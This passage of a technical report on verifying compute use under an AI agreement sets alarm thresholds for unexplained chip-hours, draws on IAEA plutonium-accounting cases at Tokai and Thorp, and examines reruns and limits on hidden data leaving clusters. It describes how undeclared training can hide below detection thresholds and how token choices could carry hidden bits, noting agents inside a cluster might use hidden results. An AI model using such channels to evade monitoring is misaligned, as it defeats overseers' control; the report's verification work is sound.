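The quality of the records affects the residual far more than the amount of waste does. Halving the share of losses without records would lower the residual to 1.4 percent, while eliminating restarts and repeated steps altogether, which would be very difficult, would lower it only to 2.2 percent. The best published figures concern restarts, and the evidence is weakest for the share of losses without records.

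Chip-hours spent on a successful experiment aren't part of the gross loss, but they are unexplained if the operator has since deleted the model and its scores. Losing the outputs of 5 percent of successful experimental work adds 1.6 percentage points to the unexplained share. A rule on how long to keep files could prevent most of this at little cost.

The inspector's assumptions can matter more than any input in the table. If the inspector ignores the hours in the scheduler's log and works from an assumed MFU of 45 percent when the operator reached 40, another 18 million chip-hours, or 8.4 percent of the quarter's total, look unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest also checking the pattern of power use, because a code change that raised efficiency might change that pattern too. With that check, the inspector could perhaps assume a lower, more realistic MFU without giving the operator room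 to cheat.

### Pretraining, research and serving clusters

The even split between large runs and experiments won't suit most data centers. The next table applies the middle values to more specialized ones.

| Cluster | Gross loss | Operator's logs | Tamper-evident logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: 10% of job time for experiments | 16% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Mixed: 50% | 24% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Research: 90%, and 16% of chips without a job | 39% | 4.4% | 1.0% |
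| Serving: all job time for users, 1% of it lost to failures | 7.7% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

(The 16 percent comes from the utilization of Meta's research clusters. The 1 percent is a guess.)

Pretraining clusters leave relatively little compute unexplained because a few large jobs use most of the chips and save checkpoints as they go. Their residual could still jump from one quarter to the next. If a training run on 50,000 chips went on for 15 days before engineers noticed a mistake, as happened on a smaller scale at Microsoft, it would use 18 million chip-hours, or 8.3 percent of the quarter's total. To account for those chip-hours, the operator would need to keep the failed model's checkpoints, which it would otherwise delete.

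The figures for research clusters are probably too low, because the estimate gives all three training clusters equally good records. Short experiments and interactive debugging tend to leave fewer records than long runs. If a fifth of the research cluster's losses had no usable record, instead of a tenth, its residual with the operator's logs would be 8.3 percent.

Serving clusters have the lowest figures in the table, but those figures assume that the operator keeps every prompt and answer. If customers who opt out of data retention account for 5 percent of use, inspectors would be unable to rerun another 10 million chip-hours of work. The residual with tamper-evident logs would then rise from 0.2 to 4.8 percent, the highest of the four. Under Cankaya's rules, each missing prompt that the inspector requested would also count as a failed check. The operator could keep the data inside the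 building and let only the isolated computers read it, but customers would have to accept that their data was no longer being deleted.

An assumed efficiency also works worst for serving. Baker and colleagues note that an operator may have good reason to give up throughput for faster responses, and demand varies over the day. In other ways, a serving cluster is easier to monitor than a training cluster. Cankaya expects that inspectors could monitor groups of only a few hundred chips, because prompts and answers cross the outside links, where the devices can hash them.

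## Setting an alarm threshold above the honest residual

Because the honest residual varies from month to month, an inspector has to choose an alarm threshold, the residual above which an inquiry begins. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms at honest data centers but lets larger violations go undetected.

### Why the limit is 3.3 standard deviations

Let μ be the average honest residual and σ its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If monthly residuals follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them fall within one σ of the average, and only 5 percent are more than 1.645σ above it. An inspector who accepts a false alarm in 5 percent of honest months therefore sets the threshold at

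T = μ + 1.645σ

Undeclared work of size D raises the average residual to μ + D and leaves the spread unchanged. For an alarm in 95 percent of such months, the new average has to lie another 1.645σ above the threshold:

μ + D = T + 1.645σ, so D = 3.29σ

The smallest excess that the inspector can reliably detect is therefore about 3.3 standard deviations, whatever the average is.

If the residual averages 5 percent and σ is one percentage point, the threshold is 6.6 percent and the smallest reliably detectable excess is 3.3 percent of the month's compute. (Nobody has measured the real spread, and the middle estimate of the average residual for an operator with ordinary logs was 2.6 percent.) With 100,000 H100s, a 3.3 percent excess is 2.4 million chip-hours, or about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 percent of peak. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, so this alarm would reliably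 detect only work more than three times that size. An excess of 1 percent would cause an alarm in 26 percent of months.

The next table shows what happens if the inspector wants fewer false alarms.

| False alarms per honest month | Threshold | False alarms a year at 100 data centers | Excess detected 95% of the time | Chance of detecting a 3% excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.6% | 60 | 3.3% | 91% |
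| 1% | 7.3% | 12 | 4.0% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 8.1% | About 1 | 4.7% | 46% |

At the 5 percent rate, a single honest data center has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

These figures assume that the inspector knows σ. If the inspector estimated it at one point from only 12 honest months, the true value could plausibly be between 0.7 and 1.7 points, and the detectable excess between 2.3 and 5.6 percent. The figures also assume a bell curve, which is a bigger assumption. A single abandoned training run can use millions of chip-hours, so honest residuals probably include more extreme months than a bell curve allows. An inspector who assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution has to set the threshold 4.4σ above the average to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent. The smallest excess that the inspector can be sure of detecting 95 percent of the time then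 rises to 8.7 percent.

### What a year of data adds

Averaging over several months makes a steady excess easier to detect if the errors are independent, meaning that a high residual in one month doesn't make a high one more likely in the next. The average of n independent months has a spread of σ/√n. Over a year, the spread falls from 1 point to 0.29, and the inspector can reliably detect a steady excess as small as 0.95 percent.

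But the errors may have a common cause. Suppose the inspector's 5 percent comes from other data centers, and this operator honestly leaves 6 percent because its researchers run more small experiments. Every month is then one point too high, and so is the average of twelve months. If σ_b is the inspector's uncertainty about this constant bias and σ_r is the part of the spread that changes from month to month, the spread of an n-month average is

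√(σ_b² + σ_r²/n)

The second term shrinks as months go by, but the first doesn't.

| Period and type of error | Spread | Reliably detectable excess | Chip-hours at 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.00% | 3.3% | 2.4 million |
| Twelve months, independent errors | 0.29% | 0.95% | 8.2 million |
| Twelve months, mostly bias (σ_b = 0.8, σ_r = 0.6) | 0.82% | 2.7% | 23 million |
| Twelve months, only bias | 1.00% | 3.3% | 28 million |

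Even with independent errors, the smallest detectable amount is larger over a year than over a month, because the year contains twelve times as much compute. If the error is entirely bias, the amount is slightly more than the 26.7 million chip-hours needed to train Llama 3.1 405B at the same efficiency.

The yearly average is also a poor test for a short burst. An excess of 3.3 percent in one month adds less than 0.3 percent to the year's total, and a yearly test would detect it only 24 percent of the time. The inspector needs both tests, but running both produces more false alarms.

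An inspector can cancel a constant bias by comparing a data center with its own past, but would then detect only work that began after the baseline period.

### How nuclear inspectors use the same arithmetic

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has decades of experience with this problem. It is hardest at reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, describe how a plant's operator draws up a balance for each period:

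material unaccounted for = starting stock + inputs − removals − measured ending stock

Without theft or leaks, the result should be close to zero, but measurement errors make it vary. Some plutonium also sticks to equipment or ends up in waste that is hard to measure.

The IAEA judges this spread against a "significant quantity", roughly enough material to make a bomb. For plutonium, that is 8 kilograms. Inspectors are supposed to detect an abrupt loss of that much within a month and a gradual one within a year. The agency's outside advisers recommended a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection and a false-alarm rate below 5 percent.

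In 1990 Marvin Miller, a researcher at MIT, argued that large plants couldn't meet this goal. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, recounts the calculation, which uses the same factor of 3.29:

smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative measurement error × plutonium handled between inventories

Miller considered a plant that processes 800 tons of spent fuel a year, the size of Japan's Rokkasho plant. With a 1 percent error and one inventory a year, the smallest detectable loss was 246 kilograms, more than 30 significant quantities.

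The 246 kilograms imply that the plant handles about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1 percent gives a standard deviation of 75 kilograms. An alarm would go off at a measured shortfall of about 123 kilograms. If someone took 8 kilograms, the chance of an alarm would be 6.2 percent, barely higher than the 5 percent chance if nothing were missing. To detect 8 kilograms reliably, the plant would have to reduce its measurement error to about 0.03 percent. Kuperman and colleagues report that the IAEA still expected an error of 1 percent in 2001.

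The formula came from a weaker goal that the IAEA adopted after acknowledging that it couldn't reliably detect the loss of 8 kilograms. The agency based this goal on what its instruments could detect. Lyman notes that the goal no longer appeared in the agency's 1991 criteria, and suggests that the agency may have dropped it to hide how poor the accounting was. An AI agreement could end up with a similarly weak goal if negotiators chose a threshold that operators' records could easily meet, without asking how much undeclared compute would matter.

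### The discrepancies at Tokai

Two cases at Tokai, a Japanese nuclear site, show how long an apparently innocent discrepancy can take to resolve. The first was at a plant that made reactor fuel from plutonium. Powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 about 69 kilograms were unaccounted for. Instruments could measure the powder in place only to within about 15 percent, or 10 kilograms, so the IAEA couldn't rule out that a significant quantity was missing, even if most of the 69 kilograms was stuck inside.

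According to Lyman, the agency asked the operator to cut open the equipment and measure the powder directly, but the operator resisted. The Nuclear Control Institute, an American pressure group, made the dispute public in 1994. WISE, an anti-nuclear news service, reports that officials admitted they had known of the problem since 1988. The operator then shut the plant down and spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment. By November 1996 it had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kilograms, which could still have been more than one significant quantity.

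The second discrepancy was at the site's reprocessing plant. In January 2003, Japan announced that the plant had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium since 1977 than it should have, nearly 3 percent of the total. In April the government reduced the figure to 59 kilograms. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports that the science ministry blamed a computational error and ruled out any removal or loss. The ministry attributed 106 of the other 147 kilograms to liquid waste, 12 to discarded fuel casings and 29 to radioactive decay.

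This discrepancy was between a prediction and a measurement. According to the science ministry's own report, MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a computer model estimated how much plutonium the reactors had produced, and the plant dissolved the fuel and measured how much had arrived. Errors in the model were one cause of the discrepancy. An inspector who predicts chip-hours from an assumed efficiency can make the same kind of mistake.

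The IAEA agreed that the earlier measurements had been inadequate. Its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, remained confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. Lyman is more skeptical and asks how Japan could give such precise figures for plutonium in waste that is so hard to measure. The remaining 59 kilograms were still more than seven significant quantities.

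Accounting sometimes detects real losses, though slowly. At Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. Several safety indicators weren't working, and the first sign of trouble was an anomaly that accounting staff noticed in March 2005, eight months after the leak began.

### Where the comparison with plutonium fails

Missing plutonium leaves the stock short, so inspectors who doubt the books can have the plant stopped, cleaned out and measured again, as eventually happened at Tokai. A chip that spends an hour on hidden work, however, then returns to normal service. Counting the chips would show nothing missing, and no later measurement can show what the chip did during that hour. If nobody kept a record at the time, the discrepancy may never be resolved.

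Plutonium is conserved apart from radioactive decay, so whatever enters a plant must still be there or have left. But the same declared training run can take more or fewer chip-hours depending on the code and how often the hardware fails, so the two sides of a compute balance don't have to match even with perfect meters.

The amount of compute that matters is also less stable than the 8-kilogram figure, which comes from the physics of bombs. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that better algorithms could let a run below an agreed compute limit produce the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent. An alarm threshold that was tight enough one year could therefore be too loose the next.

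Compute is easier to account for in other ways. Meters can measure powered chip-hours much more precisely than a reprocessing plant can measure plutonium, so most of the uncertainty is in the records, which operators can improve. A data center could also reconcile its records every day. Miller found that weekly inventories of a plant could reveal the abrupt loss of a single significant quantity, but Kuperman and colleagues note that one inventory of a large plant takes about a week.

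Daily balances would help mainly with bursts. In the example, if errors are independent from day to day, a monthly spread of 1 percent corresponds to a daily spread of 5.5 percent. If the inspector divides the 5 percent false-alarm allowance among 30 daily tests, those tests would reliably detect a one-day burst of about 600,000 chip-hours, a quarter of the smallest burst the monthly test would reliably detect. But they would detect a steady excess of 3.3 percent in only 26 percent of months, compared with 95 percent for the monthly test. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty. An undated study in the archives of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found that inspections at a medium-sized plutonium plant missed their detection goals for diversion spread over time, unless the plant's design included extra features to help inspectors.

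### What an alarm can prove

Even with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, most alarms can come from honest data centers. Suppose 10 of 1,000 data centers each hide 3.3 percent of their compute. In a typical month, 9 or 10 of them trigger an alarm, but about 50 of the 990 honest ones do too, so only 16 percent of the alarms come from violators.

If no alarm sounds, the inspector can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only an excess above 3.3 percent. Any threshold leaves some range of possible violations that the lack of an alarm can't rule out. The residual itself is more informative. If it were exactly 5 percent, the inspector could rule out an excess above 1.6 percent.

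An inspector can't tell from a failed check whether the cause was cheating, a random hardware error or a bug in the inspector's own software, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. If a violator can plausibly blame a malfunction, the threat of detection deters less. But if the inspector treats every technical fault as a deliberate breach, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

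He assumes that cheating is deterred when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain from cheating. If the cheater has a plausible excuse, that product must also be multiplied by the chance that the inspector attributes the alarm to cheating. When detection is 95 percent likely and the inspector always attributes the alarm to cheating, the loss needs to be only about 5 percent larger than the gain. If the inspector attributes only one such alarm in five to cheating, the loss must be more than five times the gain.

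The opposite objection is that violators could hide within the band that the inspector accepts as normal. Baker and colleagues worry about a related strategy, in which a state commits several ambiguous violations that together amount to a serious one. Lyman similarly complains that the IAEA was reluctant to treat discrepancies as violations, which left some discrepancies unresolved for years.

Lyman would accept more false alarms in exchange for better detection, much as travelers accept airport security. In a later paper, however, he, Kuperman and Sokolow warn that frequent false alarms may lead operators to ignore the alarm or even switch off the equipment. That risk seems serious at a data center, where the same engineers would have to answer every inquiry.

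Both objections are correct, and no threshold can satisfy both. Negotiators can use statistics to work out how large the undetectable range is, but not to decide whether they should accept it. Daley gives the example of the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. He argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and that neither came from the science.

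### Agreeing on the response in advance

Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive steps that ends with a finding of either technical error or malice. He doesn't specify what an investigation would involve, which he considers partly a political question. Baker and colleagues set out possible steps, from a request for clarification to a shutdown. They also point to arms-control agreements in which a permanent commission of experts handles ambiguous cases.

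A second check can make the evidence much stronger. In the example with 1,000 data centers, suppose a focused investigation follows each alarm and also has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a detection rate of 95 percent. If its errors are independent of the first test's, about 78 percent of the operators that fail both checks are violators, up from 16 percent after the first alone. The chance of catching a violator falls from 95 to 90 percent. The benefit would be much smaller if the investigators relied on the same faulty log that caused the first alarm.

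Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to deter repeated small violations. For example, an inspector could impose one after three alarms in a year. If errors are independent, that rule would penalize about 2 percent of honest operators and 64 percent of those with a steady excess of 1 percent. Testing the yearly average instead would detect the same excess 97 percent of the time, but a count of alarms is easier to explain to the parties.

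The milder steps mostly take staff time, but shutting down 100,000 chips for a week would waste 16.8 million chip-hours, or about $34 million at the $2 per H100-hour that Baker and colleagues use. If every alarm led to a one-week shutdown, an honest operator would lose more than 1 percent of its yearly capacity to false alarms, which is a good reason to reserve shutdowns for extreme cases.

A fixed procedure can't help if the evidence no longer exists, and it may take too long. Daley stresses that an inspector who discovers a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model can report it but is too late to give a warning. At the example data center, an excess of 3.3 percent would add up to 10^25 FLOP in three months, while the disputes at Tokai took years, so the parties would need to set a deadline for each step.

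### Announcing maintenance

If operators announce burn-in and maintenance in advance, the inspector can subtract that work before calculating the residual, which reduces the spread. The reduction may be modest, because independent sources of spread add as squares. Suppose burn-in and maintenance alone cause a spread of half a point. Subtracting them lowers the total spread from 1 point to √(1 − 0.25), or 0.87, and the detectable excess from 3.3 to 2.8 percent.

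Announcements cost little money, but they reveal patterns of chip availability and outages, which Daley warns could show a rival how reliable a country's computing base is. They also can't cover sudden failures or prove that the chips ran only the announced tests.

### Rerunning logged work

Random reruns test whether the log entries are true. Cankaya estimates the compute needed for a compute-intensive form of checking, in which the operator proves cryptographically, without revealing the data, that a model gave a certain answer. An existing system took about 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model.

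At that rate, 100 GPUs, or 0.05 percent of a 200,000-GPU fleet, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the inspector could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the day's requests broke the rules. Cankaya expects that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many GPUs for the same assurance, but that is an extrapolation from much smaller models. Rerunning the work on isolated computers should take far less computing, though both sides would have to build and guard the facility.

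The 0.028 percent applies only to requests in the log, so it can't replace the 3.3 percent from the alarm. Reruns can't detect work that has no log entry or check entries whose data the operator has lost. Cankaya's cost estimate also doesn't include training.

### Limiting unexplained data that leaves the cluster

Another approach is to leave some chip-hours unexplained but try to make them useless to a violator. Hidden work has little value if nobody can get the results out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* combines its hashing of traffic with a gateway that removes signals someone could hide in message timing or network packet headers.

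*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* adds a way to measure how much the ordinary output could conceal. The inspector picks an output at random, and the operator has to show that rerunning permitted work on the recorded inputs would have predicted it. A token that the model was certain to produce can't carry a hidden message, but a choice between two equally likely tokens could carry one bit.

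Suppose a cluster sends out a million tokens a second, and each leaves an average of 0.01 bits unexplained. Its output can then carry at most 10,000 hidden bits a second. A model the size of Beam, with 501 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, contains about 4 × 10^12 bits and would take nearly 13 years to send, but a page of text would take less than three seconds. A limit like this could keep a secretly trained model inside the cluster, but it would do little to stop a short description of what research agents had discovered from getting out. Agents inside the cluster could also use a hidden result without sending it anywhere.

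*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. The cost of equipping whole data centers is much less certain. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a verification system only if it costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. His estimate for network devices assumes that total traffic is at most about 100 times the traffic from customers' requests, but he lists the actual mix of traffic as an open question.

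Operators would also have to log details such as how many requests the chips processed together, because small differences in the order of calculations can change a model's output. Guards would have to watch who entered the building and which machines they touched, because a person can carry data out on a disk without sending it over the network. The cluster's links also carry engineers' remote sessions, file transfers and scheduling commands, and Cankaya asks how much of that traffic an operator could realistically explain. The share might be much smaller on a research cluster, where people type commands all day, than on one that only serves customers.
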